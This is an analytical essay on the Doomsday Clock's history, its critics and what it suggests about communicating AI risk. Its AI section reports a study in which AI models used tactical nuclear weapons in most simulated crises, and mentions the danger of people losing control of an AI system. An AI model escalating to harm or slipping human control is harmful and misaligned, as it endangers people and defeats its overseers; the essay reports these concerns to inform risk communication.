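# Criticism of the Doomsday Clock and what it teaches about communicating AI risk

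## The Clock as a warning about nuclear war, 1947 to 2006

The Doomsday Clock is a drawing of a clock face with its hands a little short of midnight, which stands for a global catastrophe of humanity's own making. The number of minutes or seconds left before midnight shows how close experts at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists think the world is to that catastrophe. The Bulletin is a magazine and nonprofit organisation in Chicago, founded in 1945 by veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. In January 2026 its experts set the Clock to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest yet. Their statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), traces the design to two older images, the midnight of the apocalypse and the countdown to a nuclear explosion.

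People who warn about artificial intelligence want to alert a large public to a disaster that has never happened, and they hope the warning will help prevent it. Some have built their own countdowns and others state a probability. The Bulletin's editors faced the same problem long before them, and its experts now include AI among the dangers they consider. The Clock has been running for almost eighty years, long enough to show what happens to such a warning when the disaster does not occur year after year. For the first sixty years, its subject was almost entirely nuclear war.

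### From cover design to gauge

Eugene Rabinowitch, John Simpson and Hyman Goldsmith were among the Manhattan Project scientists who set up the Bulletin in September 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. A month later, Rabinowitch and Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public and policy makers about nuclear weapons.

In 1947 the Bulletin grew from a newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover for its June issue. Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf, a painter who worked under her first name and whose husband had been a physicist on the Manhattan Project. She first considered using the symbol for uranium. Kennette Benedict, the Bulletin's executive director from 2005 to 2015, recounts in *Doomsday Clockwork* (Transcend Media Service, 2015) that Martyl listened to the scientists arguing about the bomb, sensed their urgency, and sketched a clock to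 suggest that little time remained to bring the weapons under control. According to Design Observer, her friend Egbert Jacobson, a design director, proposed keeping the same drawing on every issue and changing only the background colour.

Martyl drew the minute hand at seven minutes to midnight because, in her words in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, "it suited my eye." The position was not based on any analysis.

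The hand was decoration for the first two years. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Rabinowitch, by then the magazine's editor, consulted his colleagues and moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. The move turned the drawing into a measure of danger, so readers could ask why the hand stood where it did on any later cover, and Martyl's seven minutes became, in retrospect, a reading of the world before the Soviet bomb. The editors saw reason for deep alarm, but they wrote, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near," and told readers not to expect bombs within a month or a year.

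Rabinowitch decided every move until he died in 1973. He was fluent in Russian, talked constantly with scientists inside and outside governments, and explained his reasoning in the magazine. Accounts differ on who took over after his death. Benedict wrote that it was the Science and Security Board, the panel of experts that now sets the Clock each year. But the Bulletin's own history names the board of directors, as does the lead editorial of December 1991, which the magazine republished as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (2023). The Science and Security Board must have taken over later. It was setting the Clock by January 2010, when Physics Today's *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010) reported a move.

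Benedict said that on the nuclear side the experts look at the number and kinds of weapons in the world, what leaders and citizens are doing to reduce the danger, and whether institutions follow through on the agreements they have negotiated. She gave no weights for these factors and no rule for turning them into minutes. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* quotes Rachel Bronson, a later president of the Bulletin, as saying, "It's not a model spitting out a number." Bronson called it a judgment among experts about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk.

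### Seventeen moves

Between 1947 and 2006 the hand moved seventeen times, ten times towards midnight and seven times away from it. The reasons for these moves, given below, are summarized from the Bulletin's history.

| Year | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 | Martyl's choice of layout |
| 1949 | 3 | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
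| 1960 | 7 | Superpower restraint; scientific cooperation |
| 1963 | 12 | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | 7 | Regional wars; French and Chinese bombs |
| 1969 | 10 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1972 | 12 | Treaties limiting missiles and missile defences |
| 1974 | 9 | Indian nuclear test; missiles with several warheads |
| 1980 | 7 | Stalled disarmament |
| 1981 | 4 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; harder American posture |
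| 1984 | 3 | Collapse of superpower dialogue; arms race |
| 1988 | 6 | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |
| 1990 | 10 | Fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 17 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty; end of the Cold War |
| 1995 | 14 | Fading hopes for disarmament |
| 1998 | 9 | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
| 2002 | 7 | Fear of nuclear terrorism; American retreat from treaties |

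The editors moved the hand in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs within about nine months of each other. These weapons were far more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The editors dropped the caution of 1949 and wrote that after "only a few more swings of the pendulum," atomic explosions would strike midnight "from Moscow to Chicago." The hand stayed at two minutes to midnight for seven years.

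Rabinowitch moved the Clock back to seven minutes to midnight in 1960 because of how the superpowers had behaved, although neither had given up any weapons. They had avoided fighting each other over Suez in 1956, and their scientists had begun to work together in the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme, and at the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and American researchers could meet. The move back another five minutes in 1963 was based on a formal agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in which the two governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and both governments continued to conduct them.

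By 1984 the hand was at three minutes to midnight. In a statement reprinted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), the editors cited the arms race and an "almost complete breakdown of communication between the superpowers." They wrote that they had put the hand closer only in 1953. They described their previous move, in 1981, as a response to new weapons for fighting a nuclear war rather than deterring one. The Bulletin's later history of the 1981 move instead emphasizes Afghanistan, the boycott of the Moscow Olympics and the election of Ronald Reagan. The two accounts are compatible, since both mention a turn towards winning a nuclear war, but an outsider trying to infer a rule from the published reasons would get a different rule from each.

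The largest move came in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty making deep cuts in their long-range weapons and each took most of its missiles and bombers off immediate alert. The directors argued vigorously over how far to move the hand and settled on seventeen minutes to midnight, which was outside the last quarter of an hour shown in Martyl's design. Over the next eleven years, the hand moved back toward midnight in three steps. The third came in 2002, after the attacks of September 11 and the American announcement of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and returned the hand to seven minutes, where Martyl had first put it.

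### October 1962

The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the two superpowers close to war. On 24 October 1962, on a flight from Los Angeles to Washington, the nuclear chemist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial for the Bulletin that, he wrote, "may never be published." *Deja vu and nuclear roulette* (Wargowski, 2022) reproduces the opening paragraph. Brown thought that one wrong decision in Moscow, Havana or Washington could set off the great nuclear war by the next day. "Midnight is upon us," he concluded. The Clock next moved in 1963, to twelve minutes to midnight, so anyone who saw only the magazine's covers would think the world had grown safer in the early 1960s. The psychologist Steven Pinker later cited the 1962 setting in his case against the Clock.

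Explanations differ for why the Clock's hand did not move during the crisis. Benedict said that too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. The Irish Examiner's *Is midnight upon us?* reports that the Bulletin decided with hindsight not to move the hand forward, because the shock had given Washington and Moscow a new incentive to control their weapons. Rabinowitch wrote that the Clock should reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" in the nuclear age, not the ups and downs of the power struggle between states. By that standard, the editors should have left the hand alone even if they had known everything, whereas Benedict's explanation implies that better information might have led them to move it. The publishing schedule may also have been a reason, since the Clock appeared on the magazine's cover and the Bulletin's first editorials on the crisis,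 including Brown's, did not come out until December.

Rabinowitch's defence is the best of the three. He treats the Clock as a measure of the lasting conditions that affect the risk of nuclear war, and it was never meant to alert people to immediate danger. The move of 1963 also makes sense on this view, because the test ban and the new direct line between the two governments were changes that could outlast the crisis.

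But a crisis is also evidence about the continuous danger that preceded it. If the superpowers could come within one bad decision of war while the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight, that danger had probably been greater than Rabinowitch thought when he moved the hand back in 1960. He could have replied that the reforms of 1963 reduced the danger by more than he had underestimated it, and perhaps they did. But no setting of the Clock records a revised estimate of the danger before those reforms.

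His successors did not hold firmly to the principle either. The reasons for the 1981 move included an Olympic boycott and a new president's rhetoric, which look much like ups and downs. In 1995 the Russian military briefly mistook a Norwegian-American research rocket for a nuclear missile. The Bulletin's history lists the incident, which strengthened American hard-liners, among the reasons for moving the hand three minutes towards midnight that year. Yet soon after the far graver crisis of 1962, the hand moved five minutes away from midnight. One can defend both decisions by what followed each event, but that requires a new judgement each time about which changes are basic.

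### What kind of statement a setting is

A forecast is a claim that an event will happen by a certain date, or about how likely it is to happen by then. "A state will use a nuclear weapon in war before 2040" is a forecast. "It is seven minutes to midnight" sounds like one, and readers have often taken it that way. Benedict answered that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool." She said the Bulletin's experts study past events and existing trends, much as a doctor studies test results and talks to the family, and then sum up what could happen if nobody treats the condition.

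This seems right as a description of procedure, but the Clock's setting still has implications for the future. Danger is always danger of something that has not happened yet, and a patient who hears a grave diagnosis will reasonably draw conclusions about next year. Another weakness in the comparison with a doctor is that the Bulletin's experts have only one world to examine, whereas doctors can learn how good their diagnoses are from the many patients with the same symptoms who have recovered or died.

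A Clock setting can't be read as even a rough probability of midnight, because that would require a defined event, a period, and a way to convert minutes into a number between 0 and 1. The Clock has no period and no conversion, and even the event has changed. In 1953 the editors wrote of midnight for "Western civilization," while Benedict wrote of destroying "our world." Neither is quite an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that destroyed Moscow and Chicago would be a worse catastrophe than any in history, but the survivors might still rebuild.

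If the editors had published probabilities, sixty years without a nuclear war would have been strong evidence against only the highest ones. If the chance of war is the same number *p* every year, the chance of getting through sixty years without one is (1 − *p*)^60. For *p* = 10% that is about 0.2%, so an editor who had estimated 10% a year would look badly wrong by 2006. For 3% it is about 16%. For 1% it is about 55%, so peace was the more likely outcome even at a level of danger that most people would find intolerable. The real danger surely varied from year to year, but the absence of war still refutes only the most extreme readings of the Clock.

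The settings can be read more modestly as an ordinal scale, which ranks states as better or worse but doesn't measure by how much. On this reading 1984 was more dangerous than 1963, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was four times as dangerous. Bronson's phrase about humanity being "safer or at greater risk" fits this reading well. The editors have sometimes wanted the settings to convey more than a ranking, as in 1991, when they drew attention to the size of the move as well as its direction. *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a column in Scientific American, objects to the "faux precision" of the metaphor, and a clock face does encourage readers to measure the differences between settings.

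Even a simple ranking of years by danger needs the same standard every year, and the Clock probably did not have one. It stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, when only the United States had the bomb, and again in 1960, 1968, 1980 and 2002. Nobody ever compared those five situations with one another, and the 1947 setting was a layout choice. The Clock also ranks 1998, at nine minutes, as more dangerous than 1972, at twelve, although in 1972 the superpowers were still in the middle of the Cold War with thousands of warheads aimed at each other. That ranking can be defended, because India and Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had fought each other before, but the defense requires an argument that the Clock's setting alone does not provide.

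A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Much of what the Bulletin's statements say meets that test. A historian can check, for example, whether superpower dialogue had really all but stopped by 1984. The Clock's setting is much harder to test. A year without war does not count against it, because the Bulletin never said that war would come. Nor does a long run of such years, which Benedict explained by writing that leaders "have so far heeded warnings" and negotiated with their adversaries. She may be right, since warnings sometimes work, and a warning that works removes the evidence that it was needed. Archives and memoirs could in principle support or undermine her causal claim, but Benedict offered only the treaties themselves as evidence and did not show that any warning had influenced the people who signed them.

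## A wider Clock and its critics, 2007 to 2026

In January 2007 the Bulletin moved the Clock from seven minutes to five minutes before midnight, citing climate change alongside nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023) calls the decision understandable, since worry about warming was by then overtaking worry about nuclear war.

The Bulletin could fairly say that it had not changed its subject. *The Timekeeper*, De George's profile of Rachel Bronson, reports that writers had raised concerns about the climate in the magazine since the 1960s. Mecklin (2019), the Bulletin's editor, quotes Rabinowitch's early remark that he and his colleagues expected the atom bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box." But Martyl had drawn the clock face with the bomb in mind, and critics doubted that the clock could represent a slower danger.

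### Climate change on a nuclear clock

A nuclear war could begin and largely end within a day, so a clock about to strike midnight is a fair picture of it. In 2015 the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, published Will Boisvert's essay *Fear and Time*, which argued that the picture is meaningless for climate change, which happens over decades and centuries. Boisvert wrote that people a hundred years from now will still be weighing development against environmental damage, with no single day on which they have lost. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors until 2018, later called for retiring the Clock on similar grounds. The Spectator quotes him as writing that the newer threats are "different in kind."

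The Bulletin answers that a danger can arrive slowly and still leave little time to act. One of its officials told the Carnegie Corporation of New York that climate was "a very big driver" of the two-minute move in 2015, because scientists wanted immediate changes to prevent harm that people would feel in 50 to 75 years. This reasoning is sensible for warming, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but it gives the minutes a second meaning. They suggest both how close nuclear war is and how long people have left to prevent climate harm that comes later. When asked how the board balances such different risks, the official began by saying that it is "really hard."

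Boisvert had another objection, which I think is harder to meet.

The Bulletin's contributors have treated nuclear reactors as a serious danger, but reactors also replace coal plants and so slow global warming, which the board counts as another danger. If governments built several hundred reactors, it would be unclear which way the hand should move. Boisvert argued that a single hand cannot represent a trade-off between two risks, and many real decisions about technology involve such trade-offs. Anders Sandberg, an existential risk researcher at Oxford, called the Clock's mix of dangers a "grab bag of threats" in 2016 and worried that it could leave people unable to act on any of them.

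### From minutes to seconds

The Bulletin has moved the hand ten times since the start of 2007, and only once away from midnight.

| Year | Setting | Change | US president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes closer | George W. Bush |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | 1 minute back | Barack Obama |
| 2012 | 5 minutes | 1 minute closer | Barack Obama |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes closer | Barack Obama |
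| 2017 | 2½ minutes | 30 seconds closer | Donald Trump |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds closer | Donald Trump |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds closer | Donald Trump |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | 10 seconds closer | Joe Biden |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 1 second closer | Donald Trump |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | 4 seconds closer | Donald Trump |

By 2018 the Clock was back at two minutes to midnight, its closest setting of the Cold War, and in 2020 the board began setting it in seconds. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general on the board, told De George that some members had asked the others whether they really understood what they were doing. The board went ahead after debating the question.

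The Clock's moves have become smaller as the hand has neared midnight. In 1960 Rabinowitch moved the hand by five minutes. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), the board moved it by one second. Smaller moves do no harm if the settings only rank years by danger, because the board can always move the hand by another fraction of a second. But the Bulletin has not kept to that reading. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020), Bronson told readers that leaders now had "less time before midnight in which to make their decisions." A reader who takes the seconds as time, or even as an amount of danger, will want to know how sixteen experts could detect a change of one second.

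The New Statesman complained in 2023 that the hand had never stood earlier than seventeen minutes to midnight, and compared the Clock to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The comparison exaggerates slightly, because seventeen minutes is 2.4% of a twelve-hour dial and the Clock's calmest setting would therefore score about 98. Martyl designed the dial to suggest urgency, and every later editor has had to use it to express good news too.

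### Pinker's case and the missing method

Pinker (2018) made the best-known case against the Clock in *Enlightenment Now*, a book arguing that human life has improved and can go on improving. He wrote that the Clock tracks no objective indicator of nuclear security and that its founder meant it to scare people. As evidence of inconsistency, he pointed out that the Clock was set closer to midnight in 2007, a much calmer year, than in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

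The Clock's defenders concede the point about fear. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, quotes Rabinowitch's aim of "scaring men into rationality" in *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor*, a 2023 defence of the Clock in Salon. Torres replies that nuclear war could kill billions of people, so the fear is justified. Mecklin (2018) preferred to call the Bulletin's work "hope-mongering," because its writers insist that people can control what they invent. Rabinowitch's motive is weak evidence about whether his settings were right, since a warning meant to frighten people can still be accurate.

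The comparison of 1962 with 2007 is less damaging than it looks because, as Pinker himself noted, the editors had by then redefined doomsday to include climate change, so the two settings measure different things. The redefinition explains one inconsistency but creates another, because settings from before and after 2007 are no longer comparable, yet the board compares them every year. De George reports that Bronson asked the members each November whether humanity was safer than a year earlier, and whether it was safer than in all the previous years of the Clock.

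The science writer Tom Chivers pressed this point in UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020). He thought it ridiculous to rank 2020 as more dangerous than the early 1950s, when both superpowers first tested thermonuclear devices, and he concluded, "This is not scientific risk assessment: this is PR." Chivers acknowledged that the missile crisis passed too quickly for the Clock to follow. But he listed other occasions when accident or error could have started a war, including one in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw five American missiles on his screen and correctly judged it a false alarm.

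The Bulletin can defend ranking 2020 as more dangerous than 1953 more easily than it can defend ranking it above 1983. In 1953 the Soviet Union had only about a hundred atomic weapons and few ways of delivering them to America, so a war that year would have been terrible for Europe and the Soviet Union but less likely to end civilisation than a war fought with the arsenals of 2020. By 1983 the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads and were barely speaking. To rank 2020 above that year, the board has to put heavy weight on climate change or on the decay of treaties. Chivers noted that the central estimates of the UN's climate panel imply economic devastation and millions of deaths, which is well short of extinction. The board may have had good reasons for its ranking, but it has not published the comparison.

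Alex Barasch had made a similar complaint in *Slate* in 2018, criticising the Bulletin for neither explaining its method nor trying to quantify it. Bronson replied that Pinker should familiarise himself with the "painstaking and serious process" behind each setting. *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022) describes a group of Stanford undergraduates who tried to do this, spending hours in the Bulletin's archives while preparing for an ethics competition. They came away believing that the board had thought carefully about the state of the world, but they could not work out how any event had added or removed seconds. It seemed to their captain that the board members "figured out what the general vibe was and put a number for the vibe." She asked for a rubric that would connect events to seconds. To its credit, the Bulletin published the criticism itself.

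Latiff's account suggests there is no such rubric to publish. He told De George that the members follow no set path and talk for days until they agree, first on whether to change the setting, then on which direction to move it and how far. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defended the result as "solid scientific and geopolitical analysis" of events for which there is little data. Both descriptions can be true. Expert discussion may be the best available way to judge unprecedented dangers, but an outsider can check it only if the experts write down what would have changed their answer.

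### The charge of partisanship

Because the Bulletin publishes no method for setting the Clock, readers can suspect that politics moves the hand. *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, blamed an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events." Its main example was 2016, when Obama was president and the Bulletin did not move the hand forward even though North Korea tested two nuclear weapons. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) repeated the example after the Clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight.

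The dates don't support the example. The board meets in November and announces its decision in January, so it had already met when North Korea carried out the first test in January 2016. The second test came that September. The January 2017 setting was the first to follow a regular meeting held after both tests, and it moved the hand thirty seconds closer to midnight.

The moves as a whole do not follow party lines either. Three of the nine moves toward midnight since 2007 came under Democratic presidents, in 2012, 2015 and 2023, and the 2015 move was as large as any in the period. Six of the seven moves away from midnight before 2007 came under Republicans (one under Eisenhower, two under Nixon, one under Reagan and two under the elder Bush).

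A count like this cannot rule out bias, because nobody knows where a neutral panel would have put the hand. Jonah Goldberg, a conservative columnist, offered better evidence in The Dispatch. In 1981 the Bulletin's scientists told the Associated Press that Reagan's election alone was not a reason to move the hand, but that the defeat of several congressmen who supported arms control was. In 2017 two members of the Bulletin published an article titled "Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight," in which they admitted he had been in office for only days.

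Across these cases, the people who set the Clock consistently think that treaties make war less likely and that new weapons and missile defences make it more likely. In recent decades Democrats have agreed with them more often than Republicans have. Someone who believes that missile defence prevents wars would set the Clock differently, and that disagreement is about strategy, on which a panel of scientists has no special authority.

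### What seventy-nine years of survival can show

Pinker complained that nothing objective determines the Clock's setting. Goldberg made the further charge that no outcome could ever prove the Clock's setters wrong, writing that "their formula is always right." For comparison, he imagined telling a driver that her car was somewhere between seventeen minutes and ninety seconds from stalling. If she drove it for another 76 years, she would stop trusting his knowledge of cars.

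The joke works only if the minutes are a forecast of when disaster will come, which the Bulletin denies. It is fairer to test the warnings as claims about the yearly chance of disaster. Suppose that in 1947 one person put the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another put it at 0.1%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 79 years to 2026 is 0.99^79, or about 45%, if the first is right, and 0.999^79, or about 92%, if the second is. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the lower figure by about two to one. A single toss of heads is equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67%.

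The difference matters because a 1% annual risk means a 63% chance of nuclear war within a century, while a 0.1% annual risk means about a 10% chance. So the long peace gives only modest support to those who thought the warnings were exaggerated.

Chivers also cites President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war in 1962 had been "somewhere between one out of three, and even." If Kennedy was right, the Cuban missile crisis alone added an average of about half a percentage point a year to the risk over the whole period. Pinker explained why such estimates are hard to check in an essay for *The Globe and Mail*, which he adapted from his book and which does not mention the Clock. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the wars, he wrote, so a probability for such an event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence." He added that such estimates tend to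 be too high, because people remember vivid disasters and take gloomy commentators for serious ones.

He is right that such numbers are judgements, but so are low numbers. A reassuring estimate of 0.1% has no more history to draw on than an alarming one of 1%. The Oxford Martin School article *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* draws a different lesson and praises the Clock for not attaching probabilities, since these are so hard to estimate.

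The Bulletin has not quite avoided them. *It Is Still 3 Minutes to Midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) quotes the board's 2015 statement, which called the probability of global catastrophe "very high" without giving a figure or a period. If the board meant 10% a year, the chance of the nearly twelve years since then passing without a catastrophe was about 28%, so the absence of one is some evidence against that estimate. If it meant 50% over a century, the chance was about 92%, and the absence is almost no evidence. It is also unclear what counts as a "catastrophe". The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, and in January 2021 the board left the hand where it was. Years without a catastrophe can at least gradually weaken an estimate of 1% a year, but they can't count against a setting that implies no probability, so this part of Goldberg's charge stands.

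### Whether fear does harm

Pinker's essay also argues that frightening people can make the world more dangerous. He wrote that American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" drove the arms race of the 1960s, and that the fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. These false alarms did harm, but they are poor guides to the Clock's effects, because the officials who raised them wanted more weapons or a war, whereas the Bulletin has used its alarm to argue for fewer weapons. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres answered with examples of alarms that had done good, such as the warnings about the ozone layer that led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Pinker himself counts the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with.

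When the Bulletin moved the Clock to ninety seconds to midnight in 2023, it cited the war in Ukraine and issued its statement in Russian and Ukrainian as well as English. The Russian government was using the threat of nuclear war to discourage Western help for Ukraine, and Goldberg argued that the announcement made the threat more credible. This is a drawback of publicising a danger that one side is trying to exploit, though Goldberg offered no evidence that the announcement changed any government's decision.

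Pinker worried most about fatalism. He asked why people who believe humanity is doomed would give up anything to save it. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook is bleak and that people must therefore focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley reported the survey's wider results in *Public Perceptions of Future Threats to Humanity and Different Societal Responses* (2015). They questioned more than 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Of these, 54% put the risk of our way of life ending within a century at 50% or higher, and 24% said the same of human extinction. They also asked about three responses to such threats. About half of the whole sample agreed with the statement that Pinker quoted,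 which the researchers classed as nihilism. Over a third agreed that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil. But almost 80% agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life" to create a better future.

Many people must therefore have endorsed both looking after their own and changing the world. The statement about looking after loved ones also begins with the claim that the future looks grim, so anyone already pessimistic had a reason to agree with the first half. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether gloom made people withdraw. Pinker's figure is evidence that fatalism is common among the worried, but not that warnings paralyse them, and the most popular response suggests that they don't.

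Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. The papers covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. The studies compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a milder message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour. On average, fear appeals moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended, which means the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. The effect was larger when the message told people they could do something effective, and when it asked for a single action instead of a repeated one.

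This is evidence against a general claim that fear paralyses people, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a symbol that returns every January. Much of this research concerns personal risks, such as disease, that the person who receives the message can act on alone. Nobody can reduce the risk of nuclear war alone, and Vaidyanathan and the students saw this as a weakness of the Clock. A reader can vote or lobby, and the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s had some success, but one person's influence on the risk is indirect. Vaidyanathan also mentions an arms-control analyst, Adam Mount, who had written to people who were having suicidal thoughts because they believed nuclear war was near. A message can have a positive average effect across thousands of people and still seriously harm a few of them.

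Repeated warnings may also accustom people to danger rather than paralyze them. Liberties' *Against Nuclear Stoicism, or the Wisdom of Fear* observes that most people now live with nuclear danger much as they live with the chance of being run over by a car. Torres admits that the Clock has not inspired large protests. Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin to study the Clock's effect on the public systematically. A useful study would have to follow people for months after an announcement, compare them with similar people who had missed it, and record what both groups did as well as how they felt.

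## AI on the Clock and countdowns for AI, 2015 to 2026

The Science and Security Board was slow to take up AI and at first treated it mainly as a weapon. The New York Review of Books gives 2015 as the year the Bulletin added AI to the Clock's subjects. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board named AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons," alongside biotechnology and the cyber realm as fields that could create risk on a global scale. The board also repeated its advice from the year before about regulating new technologies, so 2015 is a fair date for the broader category. But when the hand moved in January 2015, the Bulletin blamed global warming and nuclear weapons, not AI, as Borenstein (2015) reported for the Associated Press in *Atomic Scientists*.

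For several years, AI stayed near the end of the Clock's list of threats. When the hand moved half a minute in 2017, the Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, counted AI among the growing threats behind the setting. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2019 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2019), the board complained that AI was advancing at a "rapid and largely unmanaged pace" and worried most about autonomous weapons that decide on their own to kill. It still called only nuclear weapons and climate change "existential."

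By then some AI researchers had long warned of a different danger, that people might build a system they could not correct or switch off. The Bulletin's leaders took longer to accept this danger. In February 2024 Bronson said they were "not yet convinced that it's existential," because AI might still be a tool under people's control.

### The statement of January 2026

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), which moved the hand from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, discussed AI under several headings and was most specific about weapons. The United States, Russia and China are all building AI into their armed forces. In a longer companion text, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the Bulletin's board called the use of AI for logistics and planning relatively benign. It was more concerned about command and control, above all the decision to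 use nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make that decision, but that AI might become part of the systems that inform it. The board answered that heavy dependence on a "black-box" system, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, could be dangerous even with a human in charge.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in the Bulletin that existing systems could speed up an escalating crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London put leading AI models into simulated nuclear crises, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Because the models made the choices themselves, the result is only indirect evidence about systems that advise a president.

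In its main statement, the board called AI-aided design of pathogens "to which humans have no effective defenses" a threat, but in the companion text it wrote only that some researchers are concerned about such designs. In both texts, it argued that AI makes it easier to spread disinformation and that a misinformed public is less able to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The board did not mention loss of control in either text. Two of its four recommendations concern AI, one on military uses and one on biological threats, and neither would do much about a system its makers could no longer stop.

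In February 2026, Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme about AI extinction called Doom Debates, asked the board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, about this omission (Shapira, 2026). Holz replied that the board certainly discusses the problem. "We may not explicitly list it," he said, but it is one of the reasons the board calls AI a growing concern. Shapira asked for his own estimate of the chance that people lose control of a superintelligent AI by 2050, and Holz said around 10% or 20%, with large uncertainty. Shapira objected that nobody could learn this from the statement, and Holz said he would reread it.

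Holz's defence was that the board announces one number, so its message has to be simple, and that it tries to judge what happened in the past year rather than project decades ahead. He thought history allows real estimates of nuclear risk, whereas AI sits in a "cloud of uncertainty." That is a good reason for not letting loss of control dominate the setting, but a weaker one for leaving it out of a text that mentions Starlink satellites and a conspiracy theory about "medbeds," when the chair thinks the chance of losing control may be one in ten or higher.

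By September Holz was speaking more urgently. He called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared its power to that of the atom, according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed an American report. When the interviewer mentioned researchers who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10%, he welcomed people's finally being able to discuss such risks worldwide. The board's next setting of the Clock, in January 2027, will make it clearer whether the board shares his view.

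### How much of the four seconds was AI

News outlets emphasized different threats when the Clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) put AI first in its headline, ahead of climate change and nuclear war. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) highlighted unregulated AI and "mirror life," synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which natural predators and immune systems might be unable to attack. UChicago News's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reported that the Bulletin had pointed in particular to the coming expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The article mentioned AI mainly as a source of false information.

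The board's texts don't show how much, if at all, AI contributed to the four-second move, because they assign no weights to the threats. The nuclear events alone could justify it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the board described 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan, attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium whose whereabouts were unclear. Holz told Shapira that the board treats its main threats "all equally" and that there is "no math involved" in setting the Clock.

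He also gave a reason why the question may have no simple answer. He asked whether nuclear weapons or AI would have ended civilisation if an AI system in a nuclear command post made an error and a war followed. When dangers make each other worse, their combined effect can't be divided into shares. Suppose international tension alone would have moved the hand two seconds and AI alone would not have moved it, but together they moved it four, because AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Removing AI would have shortened the move by two seconds, and removing the tension would have shortened it by four. These contributions add up to six seconds, which is more than the whole move.

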